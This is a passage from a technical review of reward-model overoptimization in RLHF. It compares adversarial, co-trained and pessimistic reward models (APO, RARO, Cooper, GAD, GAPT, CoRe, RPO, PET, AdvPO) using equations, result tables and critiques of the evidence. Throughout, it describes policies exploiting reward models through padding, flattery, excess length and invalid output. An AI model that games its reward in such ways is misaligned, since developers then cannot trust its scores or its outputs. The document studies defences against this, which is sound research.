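| RRHF | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.81 | 62.8%, 10.2% | 69.6%, 9.5% |
| DPO | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 68.9%, 14.9% | 74.2%, 14.9% |

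The APO reward model gave the better score in all six settings. But with rejection sampling, wins and losses rose by almost the same amount, so the comparisons show no real benefit. The gains with RRHF and DPO were clearer. Human annotators who judged responses to 100 prompts also favoured the APO versions.

The researchers argue that golden answers are more useful in APO than in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on them gave scores of 1.67 for Alpaca and 1.70 for Alpaca2, lower than the scores from DPO with the APO reward model. But ordinary DPO, which used no golden answers, also scored higher than fine-tuning. A fairer test would fine-tune the policy on the golden answers first, then apply DPO with the ordinary reward model.

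Only rejection sampling ran for three epochs, with a new reward model in each. APO's advantage over ordinary rejection sampling grew with every epoch. In these runs, the researchers trained each new reward model from the original LLaMA model. They also tried training it from the previous round's reward model, which produced the best policy in the second epoch but failed to align the policy in the third. The reward model's calibration error had risen from 0.057 in the first round to 0.093. Errors probably accumulated across rounds, and restarting from LLaMA removed them.

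### Adaptation without new annotation

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* presents the method as a way to adapt the reward model to the policy's changing outputs without additional annotation. This is correct in the sense that developers collect the golden answers only once, and each round automatically produces new training pairs from them. If the policy develops an exploit that the golden answers lack, such as endless padding, the next reward model will learn to score it lower even though no labeller has seen it.

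The experiments provide little evidence that this adaptation caused the improvement. The first APO reward models were trained on outputs from Alpaca and Alpaca2 before any policy training, when there was no shift to adapt to. These models accounted for at least 3.7 of the 4.5 percentage points gained in accuracy. The later gains are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.7 points for a test set of 4,700 pairs. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding golden answers to the training data.

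The same applies to the policy gains with RRHF and DPO. Those policies trained for a single epoch against a reward model trained on outputs from the starting policy but no later one. The experiments therefore compare two fixed reward models, one of which had more data. Adaptation could have contributed to the three-epoch result with rejection sampling, but the baseline in that experiment also lacked golden answers. Isolating adaptation would have required a three-epoch run with the first APO reward model frozen.

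Accuracy on held-out comparisons is also the wrong test of adaptation, because those comparisons contain no outputs of the trained policy.

The measures of policy quality share some of the reward model's weaknesses. The two reward models used to score policies also started from LLaMA and were trained on the full Helpful and Harmless training set, including the comparisons used to train the APO reward model. A policy that exploited an error common to all three models would therefore appear to have improved. GPT-4 also judged the policies, but it had written most of the golden answers and may favour responses that resemble its own. None of these measures would specifically detect a policy that had learned to copy the prewritten refusals on harmless prompts.

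The researchers did not measure overoptimization directly or plot an independent gold reward against KL. They left out PPO because it required too much computation. Rejection sampling chose among only four responses per prompt, which puts much less pressure on a reward model than thousands of PPO steps. A reward model that holds up under such mild selection may still fail under longer training.

Golden answers are also a form of annotation, and the paper notes that writing an ideal response costs much more than choosing between two existing ones. GPT-4 supplied the answers cheaply here, but only because it was a much stronger model for the policy to imitate. Developers of the strongest models would need people to write them. They could instead spend the same budget on fresh comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. The experiments do not include this form of alternating retraining.

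The automatic labels also become less reliable as the policy improves. Every adversarial pair labels the golden answer as the winner, even if the policy has written something better. Suppose people prefer a new kind of answer to the golden one 90% of the time, and adversarial pairs make up a share $w$ of the training weight on comparisons between the two. The reward model then learns to give the new answer a win probability of $0.9(1-w)$, which falls below one half once $w$ exceeds 4/9. If the human comparisons contain no answers of the new kind, $w$ is effectively 1, and the reward model learns to penalize the improvement as if it were an exploit.

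*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reduces this problem by allowing ties. Its method, RARO, trains one language model both to answer questions and to act as a critic, which reads a golden answer and a policy answer and guesses which is golden. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value $\tau$ for declaring a tie, so it gets the most reward on average by declaring a tie whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below $\tau$. A policy answer that is as good as the golden one no longer has to lose. But if the policy's answer is better and the critic can tell that it came from the policy, the critic still gets more reward for choosing the golden answer.

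RARO also provides better evidence that an adversarial reward can improve true quality, because two of its tasks have answers that a program can check. Its accuracy was higher than that of the best baseline trained without such a checker, by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 8.2 points on general mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. On the puzzle, RARO nearly matched reinforcement learning with the checker. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes several later systems that also train a reward model and a policy together on golden answers.

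Mislabelled improvements are rarely a concern in mathematics, because a policy's final answer cannot be more correct than a correct golden answer, but they matter more in open-ended writing. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov tested RARO on poetry, where its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 percentage points higher than the best baseline's. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the result depends on how closely its judgments match those of human readers.

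## What keeps a changing reward model tied to quality

A reward model trained only to score golden answers above the policy's outputs can use any feature that separates the two. Suppose every golden answer ends with a short summary but only half of the policy's answers do. The reward model can learn to score summaries highly, and the policy can then raise its score by adding a summary to a wrong answer. Further training removes this shortcut, because summaries no longer separate the two sources once every answer has one. But the reward model then learns the next easily detected difference, which may be just as superficial.

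Adversarial Preference Optimization limits this by also making the reward model fit human comparisons. Other systems get their information about quality from a rule that checks answers, a teacher that writes better answers than the policy, or a fixed task reward. The choice of source affects what is still rewarded once the policy exactly matches its reference, and so whether the policy can become better than the reference.

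### Checking answers with a rule

In mathematics, a program can compare a response's final answer with a known one. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program, Math-Verify, on 549 correct and 549 incorrect responses. It accepted 360 responses, 345 of them correct, so its acceptances were usually right. But it rejected 204 correct responses, often because it could not parse an unusual format. A learned reward model can recognize these answers, but a policy can exploit the reward model.

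Cooper uses a learned reward model to train the policy and the rule to keep training the reward model. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the reference answer and the response. For each question, the policy writes 16 responses and the reward model scores them. The policy then trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

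$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

To update the reward model, Cooper randomly picks one of the responses that the rule accepts. An assistant model, a copy of the initial policy, rewrites it into a wrong solution of similar length, trying again if the rule still accepts the result. Cooper then updates the reward model with a Bradley–Terry step, using the original as the winner and the rewrite as the loser. If the rule accepts none of the 16 responses, Cooper skips the reward model update for that question.

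Because the two solutions are similar in length and subject matter, the reward model has fewer surface features to rely on. But Cooper never uses the policy's wrong answers as the rejected solution. If the policy finds a phrase that makes the reward model accept wrong answers, that phrase appears in a rejected solution only if the assistant happens to write it. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong and contain the phrase, that question contributes nothing to the reward model's training. Cooper can therefore correct such an exploit only indirectly, by making the reward model depend more on correctness in general.

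Even if every response gave the reference answer, the reward model would still learn to score correct solutions above the assistant's errors. The policy generates the correct solutions, so its reasoning doesn't have to match the style of a demonstration. The policy could find better solutions than any in the dataset, although its final answers could not be more correct than the reference answers.

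### Learning from a stronger teacher

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) use the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, GPT-5 Chat, as the reference. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), is a form of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. They collected the teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts from real conversations and trained policies with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

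The reward model starts as a copy of the policy with an added scoring layer. In a warm-up epoch, the policy learns to reproduce the teacher's answers while the reward model learns to score them above the policy's. The two models then alternate updates for two epochs. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt and trains on their scores with GRPO. The reward model trains with a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs that match each of the eight answers with the teacher's.

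GAD trains its reward model with the adversarial part of APO, without the human comparisons. In APO's experiments, a reward model trained that way predicted human preferences poorly. Ye and colleagues did not test GAD's reward model on human preferences, so it may be no better at predicting them. GAD relies instead on the teacher being better than the policy on nearly every prompt, so moving towards the teacher usually improves the answer. The reward model can still learn the teacher's style as easily as the substance of its answers.

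With unlimited data, this kind of reward becomes the same for every response once the policy matches the teacher, so the policy has no incentive to surpass it. Yet the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 52.1 on held-out conversations, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. GPT-4o judged the responses on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own answer. The policy also scored above the teacher on the three other test sets.

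One explanation is that the policy concentrates on the teacher's more typical answers and produces fewer weak ones. In a toy experiment, GAD concentrated the policy on the parts of the teacher's distribution that it could reproduce, whereas supervised fine-tuning spread it over the whole distribution. Length is another possible explanation. On the held-out conversations, the policy's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher's and 322 for the policy's before training. Ye and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable lengths, which favours the policy in a close comparison. The extra length suggests that the policy had not matched the teacher even on an easily detected feature.

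### Adding realism to a fixed task reward

A reward model that judges only whether outputs are realistic can still be useful if another reward measures quality. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a small transformer policy to play chords along with a live melody, choosing each chord before receiving the note it will accompany. Several fixed models score how well the chords fit the melody, and a policy trained on those scores learns to repeat a few safe chords.

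Their method, GAPT, adds a discriminator that estimates the probability $D(y)$ that a chord sequence $y$ comes from a collection of human-written songs. The full reward is

$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{fit}}(x,y)+R_{\text{rules}}(x,y)-\log\big(1-D(y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the melody and $R_{\text{rules}}$ contains penalties for invalid notation, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord more than four times. The discriminator sees only the chords. When the researchers also gave it the melody, both the variety of the chords and their fit with the melody got worse, perhaps because the discriminator memorized melody–chord pairs from its training data.

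If the policy's chords had the same distribution as those in the songs, the ideal discriminator would output one half for every sequence, and the realism reward would be constant at about 0.69. The fixed reward would still favour chords that fit the melody better, so the policy could in principle learn to write better-fitting chords than those in the songs. But the realism reward would fall if this improvement made the chords look less human-written. An exploit that looked natural would continue to earn reward, because the fixed reward never changes.

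The policy's chords still contained the melody note only 49.7% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the human-written chords, whose composers, unlike the policy, knew the whole melody. Doubling the weight of the realism reward lowered the policy's rate to 45.6% and did not make its chords more varied.

The realism reward also failed to prevent one obvious exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the policy produced invalid chord notation, which a discriminator should easily recognize. This is possibly because the realism reward, $-\log(1-D)$, cannot fall below zero. An obviously artificial sequence loses only the realism reward it would otherwise have earned, and the fixed reward for the exploit may be larger than that loss. Restoring only the penalty for invalid notation solved the problem.

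### Results with fixed and changing rewards

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) directly measure how a changing reward model affects the scores of generated outputs relative to real ones. Their system, CoRe, trains a video generator and its reward model together. The reward model learns to score a preferred real video above both a generated video and a less preferred real one. The comparison between real videos still provides information about quality even if the generator matches the preferred videos exactly. However, once a generated video scores as high as the matching real one, the generator's reward objective gives it no incentive to surpass the real video.

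The table compares each system with its own fixed-reward baseline. For GAD, it shows the average answer length on held-out conversations with the updated reward model, and the length of the longest answers reported with the frozen one.

| System | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reward | Changing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Qwen 1.5B | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | 54.6% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
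| Cooper, Llama 1B | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| GAD, five policies | Answer length in tokens (teacher: 329) | 322–345 | Up to 1,300 | 372–439 |
| GAPT | Melody notes that belong to the chord | 36.8% | 47.6% | 49.7% |
| GAPT | Effective number of distinct chord patterns | 29.5 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| CoRe | Average score of generated videos minus that of real ones | 0.12 | 0.24 | Near 0 |

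Cooper's comparison of a frozen and an updated reward model is the most dramatic. With the frozen model, the policy's training reward rose to nearly 1 and its accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps. With the updated one, the training reward stayed near 0.5. The two reward models had opposite effects on the policy even though their accuracy on the reward model's own benchmark was nearly the same, at 89.4% before policy training and about 89.7% during it. (The paper prints an average of 38.9% for the Qwen policy with a fixed reward, but its five benchmark scores average 29.2%.)

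Cooper's practical gain is much smaller, because training directly on the rule's verdicts gave 57.5% for Qwen and 42.2% for Llama, within about half a percentage point of Cooper. Co-training mostly repaired damage that the learned reward model had caused. Hong and colleagues also did not test a frozen reward model trained in advance on the same number of similar pairs, so it is unclear whether the reward model had to change during training or whether the extra data would have been enough.

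GAD's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of updating the reward model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a policy for one epoch, trained a reward model for two epochs on its outputs and the teacher's answers, and then froze the reward model. A policy trained against the frozen model began to write excessively long answers after about 300 steps, while one trained with an updated reward model remained stable for thousands of steps. Both reward models learned from the same teacher, so the result supports updating as a remedy for the length exploit, though the comparison does not cover other exploits.

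In almost every comparison, human judges preferred GAD's answers to the fine-tuned policy's more than half the time. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) later trained two policies with GAD and had three other language models judge them. GAD scored higher than supervised fine-tuning for both policies and all three judges, but by only 0.1 to 2.4 points out of 100.

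The fixed-reward version of GAPT has no discriminator, so comparing it with the full version shows that a realism reward helps, but not that the discriminator has to keep learning. Over three training runs, GAPT averaged 25.5 distinct chord patterns with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a difference several times the variation between runs. Twelve experienced musicians also rated GAPT higher than an earlier system for speed of adaptation and sense of control. They did not play with the version without a discriminator, so some of their preference may come from other changes, such as more training data.

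In CoRe, a fixed reward model scored generated videos increasingly far above real ones, while motion in the generated videos fell by more than half. Updating the reward model kept the gap in scores near zero. The generator was therefore no longer getting inflated scores, but a reward model that could not tell good videos from bad would also produce no gap. The evidence on quality is inconsistent. The average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1 in the main results, but the appendix lists runs at the same training step that average 81.0 and 81.4.

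### Matching the speed of the two models

When both models learn, the policy trains on a reward that changes after every reward-model update. If the reward model learns too slowly, its scores are still fitted to an earlier policy's outputs, and the current policy can exploit them. If it learns too quickly, it can separate every policy output from the reference and give all of them similarly low scores, which no longer distinguish the policy's better outputs from its worse ones.

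Ye and colleagues found evidence of both problems. Skipping the reward model's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached with fine-tuning alone. Skipping the policy's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the reward model identifying the untrained policy's answers too easily. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter policy with a larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model also lowered the score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

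Wu and colleagues update the discriminator less often than the policy. For the first 200 policy updates, they update it once every five. After that, they update it only if the realism reward has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1 means the discriminator assigns a probability of about 63% that the policy's chords are human-written. The discriminator received only 27 updates during the last 800 policy updates. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a similar rule for tasks in which a program can check answers. The discriminator is updated only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below a threshold, and it receives only policy answers that pass the check. It therefore can't rely on spotting wrong answers and has to learn how the policy's correct answers differ from human ones.

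CoRe does the opposite, updating the reward model ten times for each generator update. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also recommends several reward-model updates per policy update. The difference makes sense given how fast each model learns. GAPT's discriminator is a full transformer about the size of the policy, with a peak learning rate 180 times the policy's. CoRe updates only a small scoring component on top of the generator's features, at a learning rate 1.5 times the generator's. The number of updates is therefore hard to interpret without the size and learning rate of each model.

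A different problem appears as the policy approaches the reference and the scores within a group become nearly equal. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so scores of 0.500 and 0.501 can change the policy as much as scores of 0 and 1. In a toy experiment, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows that noise changes the ranking of responses much more easily when their scores are this close.

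This problem also arose in RARO, the method whose critic can declare a tie. Cai and colleagues found that a critic judging one answer at a time ended up guessing as the policy improved, which made training unstable. Showing it the expert's answer alongside the policy's and allowing ties both helped. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 41.3% accuracy in mathematics with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% without the paired comparison.

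### Remembering earlier errors

A reward model that trains only on the latest outputs can stop penalizing an exploit once the policy stops using it. In the padding example from the previous section, one complete refit nearly eliminated padding and the next brought it back, because the second refit used only the newest outputs. If half of the outputs in the second refit instead come from a store where 50% of outputs are padded, the reward model scores padded answers about 1.8 points below plain ones, and padding doesn't return.

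Ma and colleagues added such a store to GAD. Half of the reward model's training pairs come from the policy's latest outputs and half from the store, which holds 4,096 recent pairs, each with its original prompt and teacher's answer. The policy still trains only on its latest outputs, and each reward update uses the same number of pairs as in GAD. The store raised the average score over four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two policies and three judges.

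In the run examined in detail, the reward model was also steadier with the pool. Without the pool, its accuracy at telling the teacher's answers from the policy's latest ones fell below 50% six times, meaning it scored the policy's answer higher in most pairs. With the pool, this happened once.

The pool covers only about 16 training steps, so it could not prevent a cycle that took much longer. RARO keeps all past answers, and removing this store lowered its accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any component. *Right in the Right Way* uses two stores in equal shares, one holding the newest outputs and the other a random sample of all outputs since training began. This keeps some examples of old exploits without letting them displace new ones. Pooling human comparisons across rounds of RLHF serves the same purpose.

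Old outputs also bias the reward. Suppose the policy now matches the golden answers, with 5% of its outputs padded, but half of the stored answers are still padded. If the reward model trains on equal shares of new and stored outputs, it scores padded answers about 2 points below plain ones, although the policy no longer overuses padding. The policy would then pad less often than the golden answers until the old outputs left the store. This overshoot is harmless, but the same bias could suppress a useful feature that earlier versions of the policy had overused. Ma and colleagues prove that stored pairs make the reward more accurate overall if they reduce its variance by more than the squared bias they add.

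### When updating the reward model is not enough

Su and colleagues also ran CoRe with a simpler objective for the generator, and the generator collapsed even though the reward model kept learning. The measure of motion rose from 68 to about 90, then fell to 19 by step 750, when the videos were nearly static. Measures of consistency between frames improved during the collapse, because a still video is perfectly consistent.

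The simpler objective set a fixed target score of 0.9 for the generator's videos. The reward model scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the objective kept pushing it to change. Using the matching real video's score as a relative target removed that push on 44% of the generator's steps. In runs of 100 steps from the same checkpoint, the measure of motion ended at 69 with the relative target and 57 with the fixed one. The full method also moves the generator's internal features closer to those of real videos.

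Training language models this way can also require a change to the policy update. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates reward-model and policy updates, using fresh preferences from a simulator. With earlier algorithms of this kind, performance dropped sharply after some number of batches. A slight change to the policy's update rule prevented the drop without requiring a lower learning rate.

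## Choosing a pessimistic reward model that still fits the data

Retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs corrects an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it. Choosing a pessimistic reward model guards against exploits in advance. Many reward models fit the same preference data about equally well but disagree about responses that the data don't cover, and the pessimistic one is whichever of them scores the policy lowest. Researchers also call this approach adversarial, but the adversary can only choose among reward models that fit the data.

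Suppose that in the three-answer example, labellers have compared many plain answers with padded ones but have never seen the flattering answer. Any score for flattery then fits the data equally well. An ordinary reward model might score it at 5, and the policy would then flatter the user 24.4% of the time. If scores cannot go below 0, a pessimistic reward model scores it at 0, and the policy almost never flatters the user.

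A reward model trained to distinguish the policy's outputs from golden answers lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses, as a pessimistic one does. But its training data labels every output as worse than the golden answer, even when the output is better. A pessimistic reward model isn't trained on such labels. If a new answer combines qualities that people have consistently preferred, their comparisons support a high score from the start. If its qualities are unfamiliar, its score stays low until labellers compare it with other answers and prefer it.

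### From a worst-case game to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that does best against its own worst-case reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(y')\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

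Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of candidate reward models, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on a fixed dataset. The weight $\eta$ sets how much extra loss is acceptable in exchange for a lower policy score. If the objective had no baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, subtracting a constant from every score would lower the policy's score without changing the loss. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

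Solving the problem in this order would require finding a new worst-case reward model for every candidate policy. It is easier to choose the reward model first and then optimize the policy for it. Swapping the order could change the answer, because the second choice can be adapted to the first, but it doesn't if the class $\mathcal{R}$ is compact and convex. This means roughly that the class is closed and bounded, and that averaging the scores of any two of its reward models gives another member. The KL penalty makes the best policy unique, so under these conditions both orders lead to the same policy.

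After the swap, the closed-form solution gives the policy's best response, whose value is $\beta\log Z$. The problem becomes

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)+\eta\Big(\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(y')\big]\Big).$$

The rearrangement used in DPO replaces $r(y)-\beta\log Z$ with $\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. Dropping a constant leaves

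$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y')\big].$$

This is the DPO loss plus a supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). It needs neither a separate reward model nor an inner loop.

An example with three responses and a single comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$, illustrates the effect. Any policy that never produces $b$ minimizes the DPO loss, even one that produces a worthless third response $c$ half the time. The supervised term in RPO favours $a$, so the policy trained with RPO always produces $a$.

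With golden answers as the baseline, the bracketed term is the same as in the golden-answer game, but RPO also has a preference loss and gives the adversarial term little weight. That weight, $\eta$, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons in the theory, and was 0.005 in the experiments. The comparisons therefore largely determine the scores of the answers they cover, while the adversarial term mainly affects the scores of other answers.

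The fixed dataset also avoids the main problem with PARL and SAIL, whose reward models can lower their loss by making the policy's outputs easier to compare. In the two-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, that incentive reduced the better answer's share to 79%. With Liu and colleagues' objective and $\eta=0.005$, the share stays at about 99%, as under the true reward.

### What the guarantee requires

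Liu and colleagues prove that their policy is nearly as good as any other policy that the data cover well. They compare each policy's true value with its pessimistic value, which is its value under its own worst-case reward model. If the true reward is in the class of reward models, a policy's pessimistic value can't be much higher than its true value. The method chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so that policy's true value is at least roughly as high as any other policy's pessimistic value. For a policy that the data cover well, the pessimistic value is close to the true value, because every reward model that fits the data must score that policy roughly correctly.

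Formally, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy falls short of a competitor $\pi$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}},$$

where scores lie between 0 and $R$ and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward-model class. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, across the class, of a reward model's error on the competitor to its error on the dataset. Both errors concern differences in reward, and the competitor's are relative to the baseline. $C$ is large if some reward model can predict the dataset well and still misjudge the competitor.

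The data need to cover only one good policy, whereas guarantees for ordinary DPO require them to cover every policy it might learn. However, the constants in the bound are very large. With $R=5$, $C=1$, 95% confidence and the simplest possible class, the bound falls below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only after about 90 million comparisons. The theorem supports the form of the objective but guarantees little for datasets of realistic size.

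Swapping the max and min may also be invalid for neural networks, because the average of two networks' scores is generally not the output of another network of the same size. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) add that the guarantee depends on a known baseline policy that the data cover. They argue that this condition often fails in practice, since datasets such as UltraFeedback mix responses from many models, some of them proprietary.

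Their alternative, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then favours responses that have reasonable probability under all the policies. Barla and colleagues prove a similar guarantee without assumptions about where the responses came from, but the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for language. In experiments on UltraFeedback, PEPO beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama policy and 87.2% with a Mistral policy, while DPO with a supervised loss reached 69.7% and 72.4%.

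The experimental evidence for RPO is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, using RPO and DPO separately on each. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, both within two standard errors of an even split. With RPO instead of DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses higher during training, which Liu and colleagues interpret as less overoptimization. But the supervised term raises that probability directly, so this would happen whether or not the policy exploited fewer errors. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) compared many methods in *Sail into the Headwind* and found that DPO with a supervised loss had a lower length-adjusted win rate than plain DPO in three of four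 settings.

### Fine-tuning a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep the reward model separate and remove the KL penalty from the game. They start with an ordinary reward model fitted to comparisons, fine-tune it with a method called PET to make it pessimistic, freeze it, and train a policy on its scores with PPO.

PET needs a policy adapted to the current reward model at every update, but training one each time would be slow and unstable. Xu and colleagues sample 64 responses from a fixed model and select the one the reward model scores highest, which they call rejection sampling. Each update lowers that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while keeping the reward model fitted to the comparisons.

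No other way of choosing among the 64 responses gives a higher score, so the policy is always optimal and the response term vanishes, as it did in the golden-answer game. After fine-tuning, the reward model predicted the comparisons about as well as before, which suggests that the data were also consistent with lower scores.

The main experiment used the TL;DR summarization dataset, with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models as both policy and reward model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each summary with a human-written one.

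| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL with penalty (nats) | Win rate without penalty | KL without penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on the PET model did well even at 114 nats. This is strong evidence that pessimism removed exploits the policy would otherwise have found. Adding a penalty to PET lowered the win rate, which supports Xu and colleagues' view that the penalty excludes good policies as well as bad ones.

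The practical gain is smaller, since the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a penalty did almost as well. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to that policy's 57.2% of the time, but to DPO's only 50.1% of the time. RPO's win rate against the human summaries was 34.0%, below DPO's 38.8%. PET helped more with best-of-64 sampling, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

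Xu and colleagues also trained policies to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The model that labelled the comparisons also supplied the gold reward. PET scored 98.3% and DPO 95.0%, but PET averaged 96.1% over two seeds, so its second run must have scored about 93.9%, below DPO.

The guarantee covers only best-of-$n$ policies. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves a policy at most about 3.2 nats from the model that generated them, far less than the 114 nats that PPO reached. PET therefore never lowered the scores of outputs as unusual as those PPO could produce. The claim that a policy can train safely without a penalty rests on experiments with small models and one epoch of PPO. A policy trained for longer might find exploits that did not appear in any of the 64 samples.

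### Estimating uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how far each score could be wrong. The final layer of a reward model multiplies a vector $e(x,y)$, which represents the prompt and response, by a vector of weights $\phi$. Zhang and colleagues assume that the representation is sound and that most of the error lies in the weights. They measure the uncertainty of a score as

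$$U(x,y)=b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top}M^{-1}\,e(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}e_i\,e_i^{\top},$$

where the sum covers all the responses in the preference data, $b$ sets the size of the confidence region for the weights, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. The uncertainty is low for a response whose representation resembles many in the data and high for one that points in an unfamiliar direction. It takes far less computation than an ensemble, which has to score every response with several reward models.

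Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the worst weights in the region. Let $g$ be the average representation of the policy's outputs minus that of a set of reference responses, and $\hat\phi$ the fitted weights. The policy's worst-case advantage over the references is then

$$\hat\phi^{\top}g-b\,\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

Earlier methods subtract a separate penalty from each response's score, as though every score could be at its lowest at once. AdvPO requires one set of weights to produce all the scores, so it is less pessimistic. For example, no single weight on length can underrate both long and short answers.

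In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and no KL penalty, ordinary PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO kept a high gold reward and stayed close to the starting model. They then trained reward models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to compare policies, with people deciding when its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. On TL;DR, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. Against a version of PPO that used the same reference responses, it won 55% and lost 39%, so the references accounted for much of the advantage. On Anthropic's dialogue data, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20% against PPO, and won 35.5% and lost 25% against the version with references.

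Zhang and colleagues criticize *Adversarial Preference Optimization* because its policy still maximizes an estimated reward and can therefore overoptimize it. The criticism is fair for any policy that trains for long against a reward model fitted to its earlier outputs. The risk depends on whether the reward model stays pessimistic about the policy's current outputs. The order of max and min is not the cause, since Liu and colleagues show that both orders can give the same policy. AdvPO recalculates the worst case as the policy changes, but PET, which came later, freezes its reward model before PPO begins and is therefore open to the same criticism.

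AdvPO's protection depends on $b$, because a region that is too small may exclude the true weights and one that is too large lets the policy learn little. Zhang and colleagues treat $b^2$ as a hyperparameter and choose among 1, 5, 10 and 15, partly by using the reward model's own scores on validation prompts. The region therefore no longer has a known probability of containing the true weights.

### When the best response is rare in the data

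A pessimistic reward model gives unfamiliar answers low scores, whether they are exploits or improvements. Suppose the rare third answer in the three-answer example is excellent instead of flattering, with a true value of 5. With a reward model that correctly scores it at 5, the policy gives this answer 24.4% of the time, and the average value is 1.97. If the comparisons contain no example of it, the pessimistic reward model scores it at 0 and the average falls to 0.99. When the third answer was flattery, the same score of 0 raised the average from 0.75 to 0.99.

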